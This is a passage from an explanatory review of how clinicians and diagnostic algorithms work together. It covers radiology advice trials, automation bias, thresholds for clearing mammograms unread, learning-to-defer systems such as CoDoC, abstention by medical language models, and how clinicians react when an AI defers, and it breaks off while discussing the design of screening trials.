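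Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each find 80 of 100 cancers, and their errors are independent, so the algorithm finds 80% of the cancers the doctor finds and 80% of those the doctor misses. If the algorithm flags a cancer the doctor missed, the doctor accepts the flag 60% of the time. If the algorithm doesn't flag a cancer the doctor found, the doctor drops the finding 10% of the time. The table shows the result for this algorithm and for one that finds 95 of the cancers.

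| | Algorithm finds 80 | Algorithm finds 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the cancer | 64 | 76 |
| Only the doctor finds it | 16, of which the doctor keeps 14.4 | 4, of which the doctor keeps 3.6 |
| Only the algorithm finds it | 16, of which the doctor accepts 9.6 | 19, of which the doctor accepts 11.4 |
| Neither finds it | 4 | 1 |
| **Doctor with advice finds** | **88** | **91** |

With the weaker algorithm, the doctor and algorithm together find 88 cancers, more than either finds alone. With the stronger one, they find 91, which is still far more than the doctor's 80 but fewer than the 95 the algorithm would have found alone.

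The better algorithm finds 15 more cancers but raises the pair's total by only three. As long as the doctor's habits stay the same, the pair finds one more cancer for every five more the algorithm finds. The pair does better than the algorithm alone only if the algorithm finds fewer than 90. An algorithm that finds fewer than 40 makes the doctor worse, because its advice leads the doctor to drop more findings than it adds.

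Assuming that the doctor and the algorithm make independent errors is optimistic, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. If the first algorithm still finds 80 cancers but catches only 8 of the 20 that the doctor misses, the pair finds 84 instead of 88.

Leaving out false alarms also favours the algorithm. It might find 95 cancers but flag half of all healthy women. A doctor's review that cleared most of those women would then be well worth having, even if it led to four missed cancers. A fair comparison needs both sensitivity and specificity for the doctor, the algorithm and the two together.

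### When the advice repeats what the doctor already knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a probability and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Two pieces of evidence should both count in full only if they don't overlap, and the paper examines what happens when a person counts the overlap twice.

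Suppose one in ten patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. An algorithm then flags the same X-ray because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 40%. A doctor who counts it as new evidence, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*, multiplies by six again, gets odds of 36 to 9, and is now 80% sure. If the doctor treats patients above 50%, this patient will get a treatment that the evidence does not support, even though the algorithm is good and its flag was correct.

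The model separates the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

The first part is the improvement that a perfect reasoner would get from seeing the AI's output on top of what the doctor knows. It can be close to zero even for a very accurate AI, if the output only repeats evidence the doctor already has. It can also be larger than the AI's value on its own. With a rare disease, for example, neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's may ever be strong enough alone to justify treatment, but the two combined might be. The second part is the loss from mistakes such as counting the same evidence twice. Extra information never harms a perfect reasoner, who makes no such mistakes, but it harms anyone else whenever this loss is larger than the first part.

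Amin and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Advice can improve the person's decisions (*augmentation*) or worsen them (*impairment*). *Complementarity* means the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Automation* means the AI alone does best. In the cancer example, the result of 88 is complementarity. The result of 91 is still augmentation, but the AI alone would find more cancers.

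The best arrangement depends on how accurate the AI is and on how much of its information the person already has.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

When an algorithm and a clinician use mostly the same information, having the algorithm advise the clinician is not the best choice at any stage of the algorithm's development. A hospital that starts such an algorithm in an advisory role and waits for the pair to outperform either one alone could wait forever. The overlap in information stays roughly constant as the algorithm improves, provided it keeps using the same sources. A better algorithm that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist will therefore not solve the problem, but one that also uses information the radiologist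 lacks might.

In every row, the AI alone eventually performs best. This follows from the assumption that the AI keeps improving while people never learn to use it better, and Amin and colleagues point out that such learning would delay automation. The model also measures overlap by a single number, which nobody has yet calculated for an ordinary hospital service. The model is most useful for explaining why experiments on advice have had such different results.

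### What experiments have found

Whether advice improves clinicians' decisions is a separate question from whether a clinician and an AI together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Emanuel and the other *JAMA* essayists relied on, collected experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Pairs did clearly better than people alone, by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by roughly 0.23.

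When the AI outperformed people, people working with it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but still 0.74 better than people alone. The essay's claim that doctors can make things worse therefore means worse than an AI working alone. A hospital that cannot let the AI decide should look at the 0.74, and one considering letting it decide should also look at the 0.54.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers with no relevant expertise.

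In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read past chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

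The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did. The radiologists did take the AI's advice into account, moving their estimates about 18% of the way toward its own. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but hurt when the AI was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. It also hurt when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

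The pattern fits the double counting in Amin and colleagues' model. In the version that best matched the data, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen on the X-ray, but gave it only about a quarter of its full weight. Giving good advice too little weight cannot by itself do harm, because the person still moves in the right direction, but double counting can move them in the wrong one. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates when they should have lowered them.

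Readers in a large prostate cancer experiment used advice more successfully. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, recruited 61 readers from 17 countries. Each read a set of scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI's suspicion scores and once without. With the AI, the readers' AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. Their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, so they found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The AI alone reached an AUC of 0.947, so the readers gained about half of what they could have gained by copying it.

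This is good evidence that advice can help specialists, though the conditions suited the AI. Three of the four hospitals that supplied the test scans had also taken part in the project that developed the AI. A third of the patients had significant cancer, and the readers knew that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment.

The first trials of language models showed the same pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed written cases no better than doctors using only their usual resources, whose median score was 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suspected that the doctors were not skilled enough at prompting the model.

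In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work as a partner. The model and the doctor each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors who took part, those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, those who gave their own answer first ended at 82%, and those with ordinary resources averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used it.

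Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, because the doctors' starting scores and the AI's own score were close to those in the 2024 trial. This is plausible but unproven, since no trial randomly assigned doctors to one version of the model or the other. The 75% also came from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

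### Following the machine when it is wrong

Average scores can hide *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. The trial of partly flawed advice that Bihorac describes took place in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had been trained in AI, so a training course is not enough to prevent the problem. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done with none. Everett and colleagues had one group answer before seeing the advice and again afterward. That group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

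These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight, because the same person can ignore correct advice that the AI gives with high confidence and follow wrong advice that it gives with low confidence. Clinicians need to be able to distinguish good advice from bad, since telling them to trust the AI more, or less, reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

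Experiments also last hours or weeks, while a hospital may use an algorithm for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Between 2019 and 2022, a large American health system introduced detection software at eight sites. When the software found a suspected clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate then stayed about the same.

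The fall could mean that radiologists had learned that the alerts were usually right, or that they had stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open. The answer depends on how many of the alerts were false, as an example with 100 alerts shows:

- If 5 are false, a radiologist who rejects 30 must be dismissing at least 25 real clots. One who rejects 12 may be dismissing as few as 7. This would be mostly learning.
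- If 20 are false, a radiologist who rejects 30 dismisses at least 10 real clots, but one who rejects 12 must be accepting at least 8 false alarms. The radiologist may have learned to recognise real clots and become too trusting as well.

False alerts may well have been common. Across published studies, algorithms for this task average 86% specificity, so they flag about 14 of every 100 scans that show no clot. The product in this hospital system may have been better, but the researchers took each diagnosis from the radiologist's own report, so they had no independent record of which alerts were correct.

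The other evidence is only partly reassuring. Death rates after the scan stayed roughly the same, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. But most patients who have this scan do not have a clot, so a change in a small number of diagnoses would hardly affect overall deaths. Death rates also would not reveal every patient who took blood thinners for a clot that was not there. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Of those whose radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, 54% had a second scan that both the radiologist and the software read as clear. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

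Radiologists also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the alerts and others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who opened a moderate share of the alerts for a closer look. It was 81% among those who rarely opened them, and also 81% among those who opened the most. So radiologists who barely look at the alerts can disagree with them as often as radiologists who examine them closely.

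To tell learning from deference, a hospital could have other radiologists reread a random sample of flagged scans without seeing the alert or the first report. If the original readers have learned, they will reject fewer true alerts than before but just as many false ones. If they have become deferential, they will reject fewer of both.

### Design choices that changed the results

Hospitals can change how advice reaches the clinician, and some changes have made a measurable difference. The most obvious change is to the order of opinions. Having the clinician answer first, as in Aberdeen, protects the clinician's independence, but it did not improve decisions in Everett and colleagues' trial. Overall scores were similar in both orders, and doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

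One likely reason is that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. When doctors answered first, the model received their answers, and its supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A second opinion is worth much less when the software has already processed the first. The remedy is to run the AI on the case alone, save its answer, and show it only after the clinician has committed to one.

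Explanations have been less useful than many designers hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference on average. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, paying radiologists for accuracy did not change the results either.

Withholding weak advice is more promising, since the AI's uncertain predictions were the ones that misled the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) designed an adviser that gives advice only when the expected good outweighs the expected harm. Advice can change a decision only when it contradicts the clinician, and each contradiction takes time to resolve. The value of such advice depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree, and on how often the clinician then follows it.

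In 100 disagreements over a yes-or-no diagnosis, the AI might be right 70 times and the doctor 30. If the doctor defers to the AI in 60% of them, regardless of who is right, the advice corrects 42 errors and introduces 18, a net gain of 24. If the AI is right only half the time, the advice corrects 30 errors and introduces 30, so the time spent on it is wasted. An algorithm designed to advise only when its advice is likely to reduce errors would stay silent in the second case. Clinicians may take that silence as reassurance, though, as radiologists seem to have done when software left cancers unmarked.

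Wolczynski and colleagues also fitted the adviser to each expert's strengths and habits. A less accurate algorithm can be the better adviser if it does well on the cases that the expert gets wrong. Their adviser added more value than conventional ones and largely avoided making experts worse. They tested it on real data but with simulated experts, so it still needs a trial with clinicians, whose habits may change once the adviser adapts to them.

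Advice affects clinicians so differently that it makes sense to fit it to the person. In the prostate study, less experienced readers gained about three times as much in AUC as experts did, which suggests giving the advice to novices first. But only 48% of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists improved with the AI, and neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted who would. Radiologists who had a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

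## Dividing cases between the algorithm and the clinician

An algorithm that advises on every case saves little work, and clinicians often fail to benefit from much of its accuracy. A hospital can instead let the algorithm decide the cases it handles well and leave the rest to clinicians. The hard part is choosing which cases the algorithm should decide. Rule-out in breast screening is the simplest version, because the programme only has to choose which mammograms nobody needs to read.

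### When to clear a mammogram unread

Suppose the algorithm estimates that a woman has cancer with probability *p*. Clearing her without a reading does harm only if she has cancer. If *L* is the loss from a missed cancer, the expected loss is *pL*.

Sending her mammogram to a radiologist has three costs. The reading itself costs *t*. The radiologist has a sensitivity of *s* and so misses some cancers, at an expected loss of *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. The radiologist also recalls a share *f* of healthy women, and each false recall costs *R*, which adds (1 − *p*)*fR*. Clearing the woman unread is better when

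*pL* < *t* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fR*

Gathering the terms that contain *p* gives the rule:

*p* < (*fR* + *t*) / (*sL* + *fR*)

The numerator is the cost of reading a healthy woman's mammogram. The denominator is almost entirely *sL*, the harm that a reading prevents when the woman has cancer.

For example, if a radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-recall rate of 1.5%, and *L* is 1,000, *R* is 20 and *t* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 / 750.3, or about 1.1 cancers per 1,000 women. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. Here, one missed cancer counts as much as 50 false recalls or 2,000 readings. The table shows a check of the rule on two groups of 10,000 women, one below the threshold and one above it.

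| | Risk of 0.5 per 1,000 | Risk of 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5 | 20 |
| **Loss if nobody reads the mammograms** | **5,000** | **20,000** |
| Cost of reading | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss from cancers the radiologist misses | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Loss from false recalls | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| **Total loss if a radiologist reads them** | **about 9,250** | **about 13,000** |

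A programme can measure *s*, *f* and *t*, but *L* and *R* are value judgements. No study can establish how many healthy women should face the worry of a recall, and perhaps a biopsy, to spare one woman a late diagnosis. Doubling *L* halves the threshold to about 0.5 per 1,000, while doubling *R* raises it to about 1.5. Anyone who sets a rule-out threshold makes this judgement, including a company that ships its software with a default setting. The screening programme should make it, because the programme is accountable to the women it invites.

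The formula should also use radiologists' accuracy on cancers that the algorithm scores as low-risk, rather than their average accuracy. These cancers are probably faint, so radiologists may find far fewer than 75% of them. If they found only 40%, each reading would find fewer cancers and the threshold would rise to 2 per 1,000.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, use a more general version of this comparison, in which the downside of asking a person is that person's errors plus the burden of asking. They note that this burden varies with workload and urgency, so the best division of cases can change while the algorithm stays the same. If a shortage of radiologists doubled *t*, the threshold in the example would rise to about 1.7 per 1,000.

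### When the risk estimate is wrong

The rule depends on *p* being right. Suppose the algorithm clears 6,000 of 10,000 women and puts their risk at 1 per 1,000. The programme expects six cancers among them, but if the real risk is 3 per 1,000, there are 18. With the figures above, clearing these women causes a loss of 18,000, about twice the loss from reading their mammograms. Yet the negative predictive value falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%. A programme therefore has to recalibrate an algorithm on its own population.

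Good calibration on average is not enough either. The 6,000 women might include 5,400 with a risk of 0.8 per 1,000 and 600 with a risk of 2.8, perhaps because the second group has an unusual type of breast tissue. The average is 1 per 1,000, so the algorithm appears perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist should be reading the scans of all 600 women in the second group. On average, fewer than two of them would have cancer, too few for anyone to notice the problem.

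The usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, hides such errors. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bins, comparing predicted with observed risk in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, point out that when a disease is rare, nearly all cases fall into the lowest bins, so patients with high scores barely affect the average. They propose giving sparsely filled bins more weight. That helps with high-risk patients but not with rule-out, where the difference between 1 and 3 per 1,000 is a gap of only 0.2 percentage points. Trials of algorithms that clear low-risk mammograms therefore need many participants, and long follow-up to count the missed cancers.

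### Learning to defer

The rule-out threshold doesn't account for differences in the radiologist's accuracy from one mammogram to another. Neither does *selective prediction*, in which the algorithm gives no answer when its confidence is low. Both methods hand over a case without estimating whether the radiologist will do any better on it than the algorithm.

*Learning to defer* does. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018), who proposed it to make a person and an algorithm more accurate and fairer together, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who worked out how to train the whole system at once. It has three parts:

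1. A *predictor* makes the diagnosis and estimates its own chance of being right.
2. A *model of the expert's errors* estimates the expert's chance of being right. It learns this from past cases that include both the expert's answer and the truth.
3. A *rejector* compares the two, allows for the cost of the expert's time, and sends the case to whichever has the lower expected loss.

Two invented cases show how this differs from a simple confidence threshold.

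| | Algorithm's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Who decides if the algorithm needs 85% confidence | Who decides under learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint nodule | 80% | 70% | Radiologist | Algorithm |
| Scar from old surgery | 90% | 98% | Algorithm | Radiologist |

The confidence threshold assigns each case to the wrong reader. If preventing one error is worth the radiologist's time for ten readings, the algorithm should also decide the second case, because the radiologist lowers the chance of an error by only eight percentage points.

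A developer can build the three parts one after another, but Mozannar and Sontag train the predictor and the rejector together. They put the expert's past answers into the training objective, so they need no separate model of the expert's errors. Training the two parts together lets the predictor specialise in the cases it will keep and do badly on those it will hand over. Mozannar and Sontag minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because a small adjustment to the program usually leaves the number itself unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust next. The substitute is *consistent*, which means that with enough data, minimising it leads to the same division of cases as minimising the errors themselves.

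### Adding deferral to a finished product

Joint training requires changing the diagnostic algorithm, but a hospital usually buys a finished product that a regulator has approved in a fixed form. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that learns which of the algorithm's scores should send a case to a clinician, without changing the algorithm itself.

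For each past case, CoDoC needs the algorithm's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. At each score, it estimates how often the algorithm and the clinician are right, separately for people with and without the disease. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.

The main difficulty is that there are few cancers to learn from. Many cut-offs may fit the past cases equally well, and most will do worse on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates, so each case also counts a little towards the estimates for neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but beat a direct search for cut-offs when the dataset was small.

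The table gives three of the results, each as sensitivity followed by specificity.

| Test | Clinicians alone | Algorithm alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| American mammograms, deferring to one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Dhaka, the product that gained most | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |

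The British result is the most important, because double reading is hard to beat. The test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading while cutting recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Calculated from the specificity figures, false alarms fell by about a fifth, although the paper's headline figure is 25%. The American test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the larger apparent improvement there is less certain.

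CoDoC also improved on both the algorithm and the radiologists at an American centre whose patients the algorithm had not been trained on. The algorithm alone did worse there than in Britain. But the researchers had first tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local examinations, so a hospital using deferral settings developed elsewhere may not see the same gain.

In the tuberculosis test, five commercial products scored chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC improved the results of three of them, but required a human reading for one in every three or four patients. For the two most accurate products, Dvijotham and colleagues then gave CoDoC an advantage by training it on the same cases they used to test it. It still did no better than the products alone. The radiologists did not do clearly better than these two products in any range of scores, so no deferral rule that used only the scores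 could have helped. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays clinicians to review an algorithm's uncertain ones.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found a more useful split for liver scans, with radiologists better at recognising cirrhosis and the algorithm better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

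All CoDoC results come from simulations on past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical". The simulations reuse opinions that clinicians gave during ordinary work, which assumes that a clinician would give the same opinion after an algorithm had declined to decide.

### Deferral with guidance

An algorithm can hand a case to a clinician and still help with it. Such systems usually either decide alone or defer to the clinician. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, September 2026) adds a third option, in which the system defers to a radiologist and also shows the AI's prediction. It is meant to show the prediction only where doing so helps.

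One study tested a guided version of learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help, covering 14 possible findings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer matched the AI alone at 92.0%. The guided version reached 97.5% and sent 38.2% of the decisions to a radiologist.

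This is a large gain, but the system reached the same 97.5% when the rejector received only the name of the finding, with no information about the patient or the image. It had apparently learned a fixed list of which findings to leave to the AI, which to the radiologist, and which to the two together. Such a list would be useful, and a hospital could write it down and check it, but it can't identify the individual patients for whom the AI is likely to be wrong.

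Another limit is that no radiologist read every image, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into a single imaginary expert. They measured only accuracy, which can be high simply because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The guided version was also the most accurate on two larger datasets, at 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for ordinary learning to defer. But for those datasets, the researchers had to simulate both the AI's answers and the effect of its guidance.

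### Errors that a deferral rule does not catch

Deferring cases to a clinician when an algorithm's confidence is low protects patients from the errors it would make on those cases. But no clinician reviews the errors it makes with high confidence, which are most likely in rare groups and on unfamiliar cases.

An algorithm has few examples of a rare condition to learn from. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the rare condition. When the methods deferred a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those that showed a collapsed lung. Deferring these X-rays more often than others is sensible, but the algorithm still decided more than half of them.

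Rare groups of patients can be diagnosed more accurately if their scores happen to fall in the range where the algorithm defers. Among women over 70 in the British mammogram data, the algorithm raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases to radiologists, even though it did not know their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the radiologists alone still raised fewer false alarms in this group.

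Unfamiliar cases are harder to catch because an algorithm computes its confidence from the patterns in its old data. An image from a new scanner may resemble a familiar pattern and get a very confident score. Doku distinguishes between uncertainty caused by missing data, as with a patient who has few records, and uncertainty caused by a change in the world. In tests on film ratings, a confidence measure that counted past ratings worked well when data were missing. After viewers' tastes changed, it was no more dependable than deferring at random. Measuring how much several models disagreed worked better but did not solve the problem.

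Doku recommends a check for film ratings that hospitals can easily use too. A hospital can rank its past cases by the algorithm's confidence and see whether accuracy rises steadily as it removes the least confident ones. If accuracy falls at any point, the confidence score is a poor basis for deciding which cases to defer to a clinician. The check covers only past cases, so a hospital also needs fixed rules that ignore confidence, such as sending every image from a new type of scanner to a radiologist.

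A further problem with language models is that they produce a diagnosis as text, so the probability they compute is for the next piece of text, not for the diagnosis being right. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, cite several studies in which medical models' reported confidence was higher than their accuracy. They instead trained a model to return a probability for each option on a fixed list. Its calibration error was as little as a tenth of the error of a text-producing model built from the same base, and its accuracy was similar on every type of task except counting cells. Its more detailed training may account for some of the gain.

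### Whether medical language models abstain

A language model can also defer by declining to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test of this built from multiple-choice questions for doctors and medical students. The test presents each question in four forms: as written, with an added option to abstain, with essential information removed, and with both changes. A model that detects when essential information is missing should abstain mostly in the last form.

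Human reviewers checked a sample of these questions and judged that abstaining was right in 78% of them. The model abstained in only 13% of those cases, and 71% of its abstentions were correct. These figures are rough, since the percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions in which the model correctly abstained on 5 out of a possible 38. The models are also from the GPT-4.1 generation, which newer ones have since replaced, so the results may not apply to today's systems.

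The comparisons between test conditions are more useful than the exact rates. Adding an explicit option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty more than removing essential information did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and a "thinking" mode made one family of models slightly less likely to abstain. A hospital should therefore give a model an explicit way to hand a case to a clinician and test how often the model uses it, since a high exam score doesn't guarantee that it will.

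Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with *conformal prediction*, which a hospital could also use to decide when an algorithm should defer to a clinician. The method returns a set of possible answers, using a cut-off chosen from past cases so that the set contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The algorithm can act when the set holds a single diagnosis and hand the case to a clinician when it holds several. But the 90% is an average over all patients, so the rate could be 92% for most and 60% for a small group. The 90% figure also no longer holds if new patients differ from the past ones.

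### How clinicians respond when the AI abstains

Simulations of deferral assume that clinicians treat a deferred case like any other. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, and then chose treatments.

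Each clinician assessed three patients unaided and then six with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the software hid the unreliable ones and displayed "the model defers to you". The researchers chose the 28 unreliable predictions by hand from a total of 135, and the AI had got only about 10% of those 28 right. The results in the table cover only those 28.

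| | Unaided | Shown the AI's mostly wrong predictions | Told that the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed, among those present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed, among those absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored accuracy almost to the unaided level, but the clinicians made different mistakes. They diagnosed fewer conditions that were absent and missed more that were present. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant.

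Overall accuracy doesn't show this change because it counts both kinds of error equally. Compared with working unaided, the clinicians missed seven more of every 100 conditions that were present and wrongly diagnosed six fewer of every 100 that were absent. If an untreated pneumonia is five times as harmful as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the AI's abstaining did more harm than having no AI.

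Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. When the AI gives no output for a condition, clinicians may assume the condition is absent, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that missing output does not mean this. The conditions for which the AI does give output may come to mind more easily. Or the message may make a case seem harder, which could lead clinicians to overthink it. Clinicians rated these cases slightly more difficult, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 unaided.

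The study was an online survey, and the unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, so they could defer cases more accurately than a real system, which would hide more good predictions and show more bad ones. But the study is the most direct evidence available against assuming that clinicians will perform as well on deferred cases as on ordinary ones. This means that *s* and *f* in the formula for clearing mammograms can change once the algorithm starts to divide the cases.

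The mix of deferred cases can affect people's accuracy too. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but only 62% when they made up 90%. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were in the majority. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have felt that a different one was due.

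The size of this effect may not carry over to radiologists, who are trained and read mammograms rather than classify galaxies. But rule-out does change the mix of cases they see. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and the algorithm clears 6,000 women, six of whom have cancer. The radiologists then read the other 4,000, of whom 74 have cancer, so the cancer rate among the women whose mammograms they read rises from 8 to 18.5 per 1,000. Each reading may also take longer without the easy cases, so reading time will probably fall by a smaller percentage than the number of readings.

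### What to tell a clinician about a deferred case

Researchers have tested few ways of announcing a deferral. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The participants had to spot animals in wildlife photographs, and the AI either gave its answer or withheld it completely. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and not for others, which makes it much easier to read meaning into a missing prediction.

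The message should therefore name the condition and state that the software has not assessed the patient for it. This is probably not enough, since the clinicians in the study had confirmed that they understood no assessment had been made. Adding how often deferred patients turn out to have the condition would help. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, and a figure shows this more clearly. A message might read: "Not assessed for heart failure. Of the last 200 patients left to clinicians, 90 had it." Nobody has tested such a message on clinicians, so a hospital should compare missed diagnoses with and without it.

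Knowing why the software deferred a case is useful when the clinician can act on the reason. If the image is blurred, the clinician can take a new one. If it came from an unfamiliar scanner, the clinician has reason to distrust the software's other findings for that patient too. If the score fell in the uncertain range, the clinician can only look at the case carefully.

The withheld prediction should normally stay hidden, because clinicians did worst when they saw it. If a hospital has evidence that guidance helps with a particular condition, it can show the guidance after the clinician has answered. Strong and colleagues designed their system for reading medical reports this way. Participants in their pilot answered first, and saw the software's reasoning, with the best argument for and against the diagnosis, only if their answer differed from the software's. The 20 participants were researchers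 who did not specialise in the condition, so the design still needs testing with clinicians.

A screening programme may not need to tell radiologists that the algorithm has deferred a case. It can put the mammograms that the algorithm did not clear into their ordinary list, with no label or score. The radiologists will still know that the algorithm has removed the easiest cases, and they should know roughly how common cancer is among those that remain.

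## Running a trial that can justify a primary role

Most of the evidence on dividing cases comes from simulations, so a screening programme that wants to stop reading some mammograms needs a trial to find out what happens to real women. Five choices determine what the trial can show: what to compare the algorithm with, whether to pair or randomise, which outcome to count, how much worse a result to tolerate, and how long to follow the women.

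### Why accuracy on past mammograms is not enough

If an algorithm flags a spot on an old mammogram that both radiologists ignored, researchers often can't tell whether it found a cancer or raised a false alarm, because nobody took a biopsy at the time. If the woman develops a cancer there two years later, the flag was probably right, but a radiologist who saw the flag might still have dismissed it.

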